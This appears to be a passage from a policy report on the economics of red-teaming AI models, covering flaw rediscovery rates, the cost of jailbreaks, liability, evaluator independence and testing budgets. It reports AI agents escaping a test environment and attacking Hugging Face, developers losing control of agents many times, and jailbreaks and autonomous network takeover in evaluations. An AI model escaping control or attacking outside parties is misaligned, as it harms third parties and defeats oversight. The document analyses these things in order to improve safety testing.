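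Two studies from 2017 measured rediscovery in different ways. Ablon and Bogart's RAND Corporation report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined a private collection of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. It measured how many of these flaws other people had found after a given time, and CyberScoop reported its main figures. Herr, Schneier and Morris's Harvard study, *Taking Stock*, used the records of four software projects to count the serious flaws that two or more independent parties had reported before a fix was public.

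| Flaws studied | Source | Share that others also found |
|---|---|---|
| Private collection, after 90 days | Ablon and Bogart | 0.87% |
| Private collection, after one year | Ablon and Bogart | 5.7% |
| Private collection, after 14 years | Ablon and Bogart | 40% |
| Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 | Ozment | Just under 8% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | Herr and colleagues | 3.5% |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | Herr and colleagues | 10.8% |
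| Firefox, 2012–2016 | Herr and colleagues | 14.0% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | Herr and colleagues | 21.9% |

Across all four projects, the Harvard study's rediscovery rate was 12.7% of 2,679 flaws. The two studies' rates probably differ partly because they cover different kinds of flaws. Flaws that people keep secret for their own use may be harder to find than flaws that people report. The RAND figures also count only public rediscoveries, so they leave out any by attackers who stayed quiet.

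Herr and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a repair is public. Records can also be incomplete. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records list only one of them. The OpenSSL rate is based on only two duplicates among 57 flaws.

Whether a search is worthwhile can depend on the rediscovery rate used. If finding and repairing the $1 million flaw costs $100,000, the work loses money at RAND's one-year rate, which makes the repair worth $57,000, but pays off at the Harvard rate, which makes it worth $127,000. Both values assume that the second finder would attack, but the Harvard study counted people who reported what they found. However, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used rediscovery rates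 to estimate how hard flaws in Chromium and Firefox were to find, and concluded that finding and repairing them clearly makes attackers' work harder.

AI tools seem to have made rediscovery more common. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a developer on the Linux kernel's security list, as saying that reports rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Tarreau said that most of the new reports were correct and that the list was receiving duplicates daily, which had never happened before. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. At that rate, repairing the $1 million flaw would be worth about $330,000.

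More rediscovery also makes slow repairs more dangerous. People who find a flaw commonly give the maker 90 days to repair it before publishing the details. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that this custom assumes nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. In the Harvard data for Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. But public records don't yet show attackers moving faster. Lbath and colleagues found that the time from disclosure to attack hardly changed in 2026, even though the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled.

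How often a second searcher finds the same flaw depends on how capable that searcher is. In *CyberGym* (2025), agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 searched the same collection of open-source software. GPT-4.1 found seven new flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common. GPT-5 therefore found 57% of the flaws that GPT-4.1 found, while GPT-4.1 found 18% of those that GPT-5 found. A developer with a weak searcher will mostly fix failures that a strong attacker would also have found, which makes those repairs valuable, but will miss most of the failures the attacker could find.

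The same overlap gives an estimate of how many flaws both models missed. If GPT-4.1 finds 18% of all the flaws, the seven it found suggest a total of 38 or 39. Together the two models found 25, so 13 or 14 would remain. The true number is probably higher, because both models tend to find the easy flaws. An AI developer could estimate this for its own model by having two teams search it independently.

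### Effort as a measure of safety

In *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (April 2024), Rehse, Valet and Walter, economists at the German research institute ZEW, argue that red teaming often lacks a clear goal, so nobody can tell when a model has been tested enough. They propose that testers measure safety by how much effort, in money or skill, it takes to make the model fail in a particular setting. The setting matters because inventing facts is acceptable in fiction but harmful in political news.

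Since no test can rule out every failure, Rehse and colleagues would report how likely a failure is at each level of effort. For independent attempts, the chance that an attacker succeeds after spending *B* is 1 − e^(−B/K), where *K* is the cost to break. The table shows this chance for the two models in the first example, before and after the search.

| Attacker's spending | Chance of success, cost to break $500 | Chance of success, cost to break $10,000 |
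|---|---|---|
| $100 | 18% | 1% |
| $500 | 63% | 5% |
| $1,000 | 86% | 10% |
| $10,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

A regulator or customer could compare such a table with what an attacker might gain. A count of failures does not allow that comparison.

The AI Security Institute has reported effort in this way. According to The Decoder, its researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. At $150 an hour, one person's labour would have cost $900. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how effective the final version of them was.

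One such result measures the average only very roughly. If the time to a first success varies as it does in the model above, a result of six hours is compatible with an average anywhere from under two hours to more than 200. Several teams working separately would give a much better estimate. The result also depends on the testers' skill, so a developer should report who the testers were and what access they had.

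Rehse and colleagues propose paying red teamers more for new or severe failures and having separate validators judge the results. Rewarding novelty discourages testers from submitting the same trick repeatedly. But it also changes what the effort measures, because real attackers will use known tricks. A developer that wants to know the cost to break a model should record the cheapest successful attack of any kind, and use the novelty rewards to extend the search.

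### Raising the cost of the cheapest route

By October 2024 Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that nobody can make an AI system impossible to break. They cite research showing that a long enough prompt can draw out any output the model has any chance of producing. A developer's realistic goal is therefore to make a successful attack cost much more than the attacker would gain, as is usual in computer security.

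In January 2025, most models were still judged cheap to jailbreak. This explains why real attackers tended to use simple methods, which often worked as well as sophisticated ones. A red team should therefore try simple attacks first. If one succeeds for $20, a costly search for exotic attacks won't raise the cost of breaking the model until the developer has dealt with the cheap one.

An attacker's cheapest route may not involve the model at all. In one product, Microsoft's team found a well-known kind of security flaw in an outdated video-processing component. If attackers can exploit a component like that for $200, spending $30,000 to raise the cost of breaking the model to $10,000 will not deter them. The developer would do much better to spend first on updating the component.

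Microsoft used repeated rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models. Testers need to measure how much it costs to break the model again after each round, because a repair can create new weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that the law can deter attackers through the risk of punishment. A 1% chance of a penalty equivalent to losing $500,000 adds $5,000 to the expected cost of an attack, so the developer's search needs to add only the other $5,000 of the $10,000.

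Deterrence does not protect people who trigger failures by accident, such as a distressed user who gets a harmful reply, because they are not weighing effort against a payoff. For these failures, the developer should go back to expected harm and estimate how often ordinary use would produce them.

### What flaws and attacks cost now

Defenders tend to pay less for an unpublished software flaw than the $50,000 to $100,000 that EquiStamp quoted to Axios. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) reports that an AI system found 39 new flaws in Windows software and that the flaws earned $203,000 in bounties, about $5,200 each. The flaws may differ in value, but the gap fits Herr and colleagues' observation that malicious buyers almost always outbid the software's maker.

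AI can now find a way into some networks for much less money. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

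At $168 a run, the price of a $50,000 flaw would pay for almost 300 runs. The two aren't equivalent, though, because a flaw in widely used software may open thousands of networks. The test also left out several obstacles that would raise a real attacker's costs. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error gave the model more initial access than the institute intended, much as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The institute still considers the result a minimum for what these models can do.

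Because the attack itself is so cheap, most of an attacker's cost may come from getting past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker earns $10,000 from breaking into a network and spends $168 on each break-in once the model cooperates. A jailbreak that works on 1,000 networks is then worth about $9.8 million, and a developer relying on search alone would have to spend three times that, or about $29 million, to deter someone from looking for it. If monitoring stops the attacker after ten networks, the jailbreak is worth about $98,000 and the search costs about $295,000, so fast detection can replace a great deal of searching.

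Attacking smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, can earn far more than it costs. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack simulated copies of 200 contracts that real attackers had already exploited. The best agent made $57.4 million in simulated profit, an average of $287,000 per contract, at a cost of $2.39 per contract. A few large thefts could account for most of that profit. A real attacker would also have to find vulnerable contracts, but even if only one in 10,000 were vulnerable, checking contracts at the same price would cost about $24,000 per success.

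Cheaper AI also lowers the developer's costs, so the rule of three times the payoff still holds when both sides have the same tools. But repairs may not become cheaper as quickly. In the same benchmark, the best score was 43.7% for exploiting flaws and only 23.4% for patching them.

Falling prices also favour spreading the search over time. Suppose the price of an attempt halves every six months and the payoff stays at $10,000. After two years, attackers can afford to look for failures 16 times as rare. Searching that deeply before release would take 9.6 million attempts and cost $480,000 at today's price. The developer could instead spend $30,000 before release and double its total number of attempts each time the price halves. Each doubling would cost $15,000, bringing the total to $90,000 after two years. This works only if the model stays the same apart from repairs and every user gets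 those repairs. A developer cannot ensure this once it has published the weights.

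## Why developers may search less than society would want

A developer has a reason to stop searching too early if it bears only part of the harm its model causes. In the two-curve example, the expected harm without a search was $100 million. Suppose the developer bears a tenth of this and other people bear the rest. It will then spend another dollar on searching only if that dollar removes at least $10 of total harm. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

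| Curve | Share of harm the developer bears | Its best spend | Harm that remains | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | All | 7.8 | 2 | 9.8 |
| Exponential | A tenth | 3.2 | 20 | 23.2 |
| Hyperbolic | All | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | A tenth | 2.2 | 31.6 | 33.8 |

On the exponential curve, stopping early saves the developer $4.6 million but raises the expected harm by $18 million. If the developer's share of the harm were 2% or less, it would not search at all. On the hyperbolic curve, that threshold is 1%.

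### Where the gap comes from

Many victims have no dealings with the developer. Hugging Face had no part in the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, but it still had to respond to the attack. A developer has no financial reason to count such losses unless a court makes it pay or the publicity reduces its sales. Victims may also be unable to prove which model harmed them. If only one in ten recovers the loss, the developer pays for a tenth of the harm, as in the example.

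Some losses are also larger than the developer could pay. Suppose a failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $20 billion of damage, and the developer is worth $1 billion. The expected harm is $20 million, but the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is no more than $1 million. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay the whole $20 billion. This reason for searching too little matters most for small companies, and for catastrophes that would bankrupt even a large one.

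Competition makes delay more expensive for the developer than for society. Suppose each $1 million of searching delays the launch and costs the developer $1 million in sales, of which $800,000 goes to a rival with an equally good model. Society loses only the other $200,000. On the exponential curve, society would want a search of about $7.5 million, but the developer that bears a tenth of the harm would spend $1.8 million and leave $40 million of harm. The opposite can happen when a model is worth far more to its users than the developer can charge them. Society then loses more from delay than the developer does, so the developer may test the model for too long.

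Rivals can also use a developer's results without paying for them. Attacks often work on several models, as one template did on nine models in the public contest described earlier. Suppose five developers have similar models, and a $2 million search would save each of them $1 million. The search is worth $5 million in total, but no developer would pay for it alone. They could split the cost at $400,000 each, although each would prefer the other four to pay. A developer that keeps its results secret avoids helping its rivals, but those rivals must then repeat the search or go without it.

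### Reputation, customers and insurers

A good safety record can win customers. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* compares AI evaluation with Euro NCAP, which has given new cars independent crash-test ratings since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because they value strong ratings. But a safer car protects the person who buys it, whereas most people who pay for a chatbot would not be the victims if it helped someone make a poison. Reputation therefore probably does more to prevent harm to customers than harm to strangers.

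Business customers can ask for more than a rating. A shop that lets an agent place orders will have to pay for the agent's mistakes, so it may demand test results or a promise of compensation before it signs a contract. If 50 such customers would each pay $100,000 more for a well-tested agent, testing it well would bring the developer an extra $5 million. But these customers have little reason to pay for protection against harm to others.

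An insurer that would have to pay for a failure has a reason to check how well the developer searched. If a search reduces expected insured losses by $10 million and the insurer can verify this, competition should lower the premium by roughly that amount. If the insurer can't tell a thorough search from a poor one, it will charge the same premium for either. Insurance then weakens the incentive to search, because the developer no longer bears the insured loss. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws lessons from nuclear power. American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident up to a legal limit, which gives each of them a stake in the others' safety. Insurers of AI developers have much less experience to draw on when setting premiums.

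The other main pressure is the threat of paying damages. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argue in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that liability should be the key mechanism for regulating AI, and that lawmakers should divide it carefully between developers and deployers, the businesses that use the models. The division matters because each side controls different precautions. If the shop paid for every bad order, the developer would have less reason to search for the model's weaknesses, but if the developer paid for them all, the shop would have less reason to limit what its agent can buy.

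### A model of testing and liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) use an economic model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* to work out whether testing, liability or both would close the gap. In the model, a single developer chooses how novel to make an AI algorithm. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its harm to society is more uncertain. The developer sells the algorithm to *N* households and charges each its full value to that household. Its use then harms everybody equally, including the developer.

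If the algorithm is worth *B* in total and does harm *h* to each person, the developer gains from releasing it when *B* is greater than *h*. Society gains only when *B* is greater than (*N* + 1)*h*, where *N* is the number of households. Suppose there are 999 households, the algorithm is worth $1 million, and it does $50,000 of harm to each person. The developer gains a net $950,000, while the total harm is $50 million.

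Before a full release, the developer can let a tiny group use the algorithm for one period. In the model, this test reveals the harm exactly, and its only real drawback is the delay. Both the developer and society prefer to test first when the harm is very uncertain, and to release at once when there is little uncertainty. At intermediate levels of uncertainty, the developer skips a test that society would want.

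Guerreiro and colleagues find that a regulator cannot solve the problem just by controlling tests and approving only beneficial releases. The developer ignores most of the harm that approved algorithms do, so it still makes the algorithm too novel. Making the developer pay for all the harm solves the problem, because the developer then faces the same costs and benefits as society, but the payments could far exceed its revenue.

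They therefore also consider liability capped at the developer's revenue. If a test has revealed the $50 million harm, the developer still withdraws the algorithm, because releasing it would mean handing over its entire $1 million and suffering its own $50,000 loss. The cap matters when the harm is still unknown. Suppose there is a 10% chance of the $50 million harm and a 90% chance of none. An immediate release would do $5 million of expected harm for a $1 million benefit, so society would test first. But the developer expects to pay only $100,000 in damages and lose $5,000 itself, so it releases without testing.

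Mandatory testing fixes this. The table shows which of the developer's decisions match what is best for society under each rule.

| Rule | How novel to make it | Whether to test first | Whether to release after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing rule or liability | No | No | No |
| Mandatory testing alone | No | Yes* | No |
| Capped liability alone | No | No | Yes |
| Mandatory testing and capped liability | Yes* | Yes* | Yes |
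| Unlimited liability alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

\* When testing is worth the delay to society.

With both rules in place, the regulator doesn't need to approve releases, because a developer that knows about serious harm will withdraw the algorithm itself. The rules delay some algorithms that are safe enough to release immediately. Guerreiro and colleagues still consider the result close to the best possible outcome, since a test usually takes up only a small part of an algorithm's useful life.

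This conclusion depends heavily on the test revealing all the harm. A small group of users would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a billion conversations. The developer would then release the AI model without knowing about that harm, and the cap would again keep most of it out of the developer's calculation. The paper's model also has only one developer, so it leaves out the race to release first and the temptation to rely on rivals' tests. The case for combining the two rules is good when tests can find the failures, but much weaker for rare catastrophes. Guerreiro and colleagues also acknowledge that regulators would need considerable expertise and computing power to measure the harm.

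### The incentive not to look

In that model, the developer pays for harm whether or not it knew about the failure. But courts often ask what a company knew or should have known, so a record of a failure can become evidence against the developer that found it.

Suppose a failure has a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm and would cost $500,000 to repair. The victims would win in court 10% of the time if the developer had never found the failure, and 90% of the time if its records showed that it had. A developer that never looks expects to pay $100,000 in damages. One that finds the failure and leaves it expects to pay $900,000, so it would rather spend $500,000 on the repair. Finding the failure therefore makes the developer $400,000 worse off, even though the $500,000 repair prevents $1 million of expected harm.

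Lawmakers could offer a safe harbour, which is legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions. If the law kept all test records out of court, searching would no longer increase the developer's expected damages. But a developer that found the failure would leave it in place, because $100,000 in damages is cheaper than a $500,000 repair. If the law protected only records of failures that the developer had repaired, a developer that found the failure would still have an incentive to repair it. But the developer would do better not to search, because the repair costs more than the damages it expects to pay if it doesn't know about the failure.

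A duty to test would make ignorance more expensive. If victims of a developer that failed to look also won 90% of the time, not looking would cost it $900,000. The developer would then pay up to $400,000 for a search that was certain to find the failure. Strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove that the developer was at fault, could have the same effect. But a developer might meet a duty to test with a search too shallow to find much. A safe harbour for repaired failures would still be a useful addition, because it would make developers less afraid to share what they find with rivals.

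### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The suit concerns the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that Bonta accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety.

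METR's investigation had already confirmed that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but no court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment it had not properly secured. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number alone doesn't show how serious the incidents were.

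Some of these allegations match the reasons developers may search less than society would want. Bonta argues that outsiders should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, and that OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety. If he wins, the penalties and any court-ordered changes would make OpenAI bear more of the cost of such incidents.

The suit could discourage developers from looking for failures or encourage them to look harder. Bonta relies partly on what OpenAI knew about its models, which might lead other developers to keep fewer records. But he also blames OpenAI for missing the warning signs and for learning of the attack from its victim. If the court accepts that argument, a developer could not protect itself by staying ignorant. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by handing over little more than public information and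 redacted messages. If that is true, the prospect of a lawsuit may also make developers less willing to share what they find.

### Paying outsiders to search

A developer's own staff may hesitate to report a failure that would delay a launch. Outsiders may be less reluctant, depending on who pays them and for what. Rehse and colleagues, who proposed measuring safety by the effort needed to make a model fail, want an independent organiser to recruit the red teamers and the validators who check their results. Developers currently set the rewards and decide what to report, so they can pick the most flattering results. Red teamers also often judge their own success.

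This proposal's extra pay for new failures would also help to coordinate a large group, because red teamers would earn more by searching where others have not. Rewards also need to reflect severity. If the organiser paid $100 for any failure, a red teamer might take the easy option of getting the model to tell 50 rude jokes, rather than spend a week finding one dangerous failure. A $20,000 reward for the dangerous failure would change that choice.

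Rehse and colleagues propose that developers pay outsiders to search for failures, as companies pay for audits of their accounts. This would give developers a reason to find and repair failures before the outsiders start. If outsiders earn $5,000 for each new failure and can find 100, the developer owes $500,000 in rewards. Repairing 80 of those failures beforehand would reduce that to $100,000. To protect small companies, governments could subsidise their red teaming or lend them money for it.

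A developer may hire whichever evaluator finds the fewest failures. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, warn that private companies that evaluate language models can have financial incentives and conflicts of interest, and that their evaluations can be biased even when they act in good faith. Paying an evaluator for each failure it finds gives it less reason to be lenient within a single search, but it still has reason to please the developer, who will choose the next evaluator.

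Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture shows how hard this problem is to avoid. In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture the first evaluator to work inside the company, where it will red-team new models and test safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or government, but that neither source existed yet.

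### Evaluators who depend on access

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it cannot examine unreleased models unless the companies let it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it wants the public to be able to hold it accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help criminals or competitors. Its solution is to show that information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, a standard that is hard to reconcile with its payments to Accenture.

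Six METR employees received equipment and workspace from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, adds that Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports but can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can tell readers whether it considers the removals justified.

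A month before these terms appeared, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR could not provide effective oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the plan to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges replied that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. He also pointed to METR's free usage, worth millions of dollars, and to its staff's social ties with employees of AI companies, which METR had disclosed. He added that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to monitor a company of thousands.

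The objection about size is the weaker one. Six people can't follow everything that happens at Anthropic, but a single METR employee found new vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring within three weeks. The right to publish also answers part of the criticism. Dependence on access is a more serious problem, and METR's own reports support Gyges on this point. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that this influenced how it designed the assessment, including its decision to offer companies a silent exit. An evaluator in this position may soften a report without anyone asking it to.

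Redactions can also leave the public with little evidence to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, a broader right than it had described three weeks before. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

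A pooled fund would make evaluators less dependent on the developers they assess. If every developer paid into the fund and its managers assigned the evaluators, an evaluator would not lose its next contract for writing a harsh report. The developer could still refuse to give that evaluator access again, so the fund would also need a law or a binding contract that guarantees access.

### Visible tests that find little

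The pressure to look safe can also make developers spend too much on the wrong tests. Customers can see how many attempts a developer made to find failures or how many outside experts it hired, but not the residual risk. A developer therefore has a reason to pay for tests that will look good in an announcement, even if it expects them to find almost nothing.

Suppose a developer spends $1 million on repeating familiar attacks against a well-defended model. The tests remove $50,000 of expected harm, but announcing them brings in $2 million of profit that would otherwise have gone to rivals. The developer gains, while society has spent $1 million to prevent $50,000 of expected harm. If every rival runs the same tests, no company wins customers from the others, and each has still spent $1 million.

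A developer might pay for familiar tests but turn down a search that would benefit society more. If spending $1 million to look for a rare, dangerous failure would remove $5 million of expected harm, a developer that bears a tenth of that harm would save only $500,000, so it would reject the search. Developers publish so little about their spending that outsiders can't tell how common this is, but a large total budget doesn't prove that a developer searched well.

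Mandatory tests could increase the waste if the rules specified only the number of attempts. Customers and regulators would learn more by asking how many new types of failure the testers had found with the last tenth of the budget, how severe those failures were, and which methods the testers had used for the first time. A developer that had spent most of its money repeating old attacks would have few new failures or methods to report.

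## Should rules set the budget by training compute, by time or by expected harm?

A developer that bears only part of the harm its model could do will tend to stop searching too early, and a rule can make it continue. Lawmakers could require the developer to devote a share of its computing power or research budget to the search, test for a minimum number of days, spend an amount tied to the expected harm, or achieve a particular result. Most proposals from 2026 concern safety research or the speed of AI development, so they need some adjustment to fit the search for failures.

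### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, including by red teaming, and reduce the risks it finds. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 promise their evaluators adequate computing power, staff and engineering support, but the code doesn't define "adequate". It is more specific about time. An appendix quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

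Neither the EU's rules nor the state laws in California and New York set an amount that a developer must spend on testing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise the results when they release a model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. The dollar figures in the two laws determine which companies they cover, how large a disaster counts as catastrophic and how high the fines can go.

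Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, though none was law in early December 2026: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None would override stronger state laws. The regulator would still have to decide how much searching for failures to expect from developers before release.

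### A share of compute or research spending

A percentage is the simplest budget rule. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that in 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI.

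The size of a percentage budget depends heavily on what the percentage is measured against. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of what the company had four years later.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests setting minimum shares for how a company uses its total computing power. About 70% would go to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The safety share would start near 5%, low enough to do little damage even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and would rise once the arrangement seemed to produce real progress on safety.

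Auditors can check a budget set as a share of computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% to make models more capable, 19% to serve customers, 4% to run filters that guard its products and 4% for other research, with some chips idle. A regulator would need to add a category for testing, because red teaming could fit under several of these. A budget set as a share also grows with the company, so lawmakers don't have to revise it every year.

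The obvious way for a company to cheat is to label capability research as safety research. The two overlap so much that the AI Futures Project doubts a regulator could separate them. It would instead require companies to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay for all the work and give the benefits to its competitors. But researchers might avoid using the company's real code, which would make their work less relevant.

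Publishing red-teaming results is a poor solution because attackers can use a new jailbreak until the developer fixes the weakness, and the same jailbreak often works on other companies' models. Auditors would have to read the results in private and notice when a developer was using its budget on familiar attacks that it expected to fail.

A rule based on training compute would often set the wrong budget even for an honest developer, because models trained with equal computing power can need very different amounts of searching. Suppose two models each cost $500 million to train, and a rule requires developers to spend 2% of that, or $10 million, on the search. One model translates text and has no tools, and the other is an agent that handles payments and orders laboratory supplies. Without a search, the expected harm from failures is $4 million for the translator and $1 billion for the agent.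 If both follow the hyperbolic curve from the earlier example, the best budget is $1 million for the translator and $30.6 million for the agent. Under the rule, the total cost of searching and remaining harm is about $7 million higher than necessary for the translator and about $39 million higher for the agent.

A developer should search for failures for longer if it publishes a model's weights than if it keeps the model on its own servers, even though the training compute is the same.

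Training compute also becomes a worse guide over time, because developers learn to reach the same ability with less of it. The required budget then falls even though the potential harm stays the same. A developer could make it fall faster by training a small model on a large one's answers, which can pass on much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

### Who gives up the computing power

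Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built an economic model to work out whether extra computing power for safety work should be taken from serving customers or from capability research. The model covers safety research, which builds up knowledge that makes later AI safer, but not the testing of a particular AI model before release.

Gan's imaginary company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 45% serving customers and 5% in safety research. Its capability, *F*, runs from 0, when AI can fully automate coding, to 1, when it outperforms the top human experts at nearly everything. Progress follows

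dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

where *K* is the company's total computing power, *x* is the share in capability research and φ(F) is how productive research is with the help of the current AI. With ε at 1/2, halving the research share slows progress to about 71% of its former speed. At the starting shares, the company gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, and Gan assumes a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and is not a measurement.

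In the model, some danger builds up every month that an AI of a given capability is in use, and some comes with each increase in capability, however fast or slow. Slowing research therefore adds some danger because each stage lasts longer, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before the more dangerous stages. A regulator tries to minimise the total danger without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or delaying any stage by more than a year.

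Taking computing power from customers for extra safety research leaves the timetable unchanged. Taking it from capability research delays the day when that research finishes and frees its chips for other uses. The better source depends on how many of those chips customers could then use. If they could use all of them, their share of computing power would rise from 45% to 95% when capability research finished. Customers would lose a lot if that were delayed, so the extra safety research should use their computing power. If customers could use none of the freed chips, they would lose much less from a delay, and capability research should contribute. The choice switches at a customer share of 63.5% after capability research finishes.

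If customers fund the extra research and it is concentrated early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Who should pay depends on how computing power is divided at the start. When capability research takes more than 64% of it, capability research becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use every freed chip. Gan cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing went to something other than paying customers.

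Gan finds that safety research should come early because knowledge gained early protects everything that follows. This applies only partly to testing, since most red-team findings are less lasting, and a fix to one model may not carry over to the next. A developer can reuse an automated attacker such as GPT-Red, which makes it more like the knowledge in Gan's model, so there is a good case for building such tools early and spending on individual searches later.

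### A minimum testing period

Time is easier to audit than spending, since an inspector mainly needs two dates. The best-known proposal, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). During that time the company would not be allowed to use the model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

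This is a limit on how fast AI can help build better AI. It would not delay a public release or require the company to use the waiting period for testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risk assessments and testing as separate requirements. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay could grow.

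*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes something closer to a testing rule. Before using a new model for anything except safety tests, the developer would file a hash (a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights) with an auditor, then wait at least 10 calendar days. The minimum might later rise to 90 days, because more capable models have problems that take longer to surface, such as those that appear only in long tasks or among many agents working together. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one particular version, for example to counter a harmful model already causing damage.

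The fingerprint prevents a developer from testing one version and using another, for example by starting the testing period with a half-trained model and using the finished one as soon as the period ends. Developers could still claim that a new model was not capable enough for the rule to apply, so annawang proposes penalising those whose claims turn out to be wrong.

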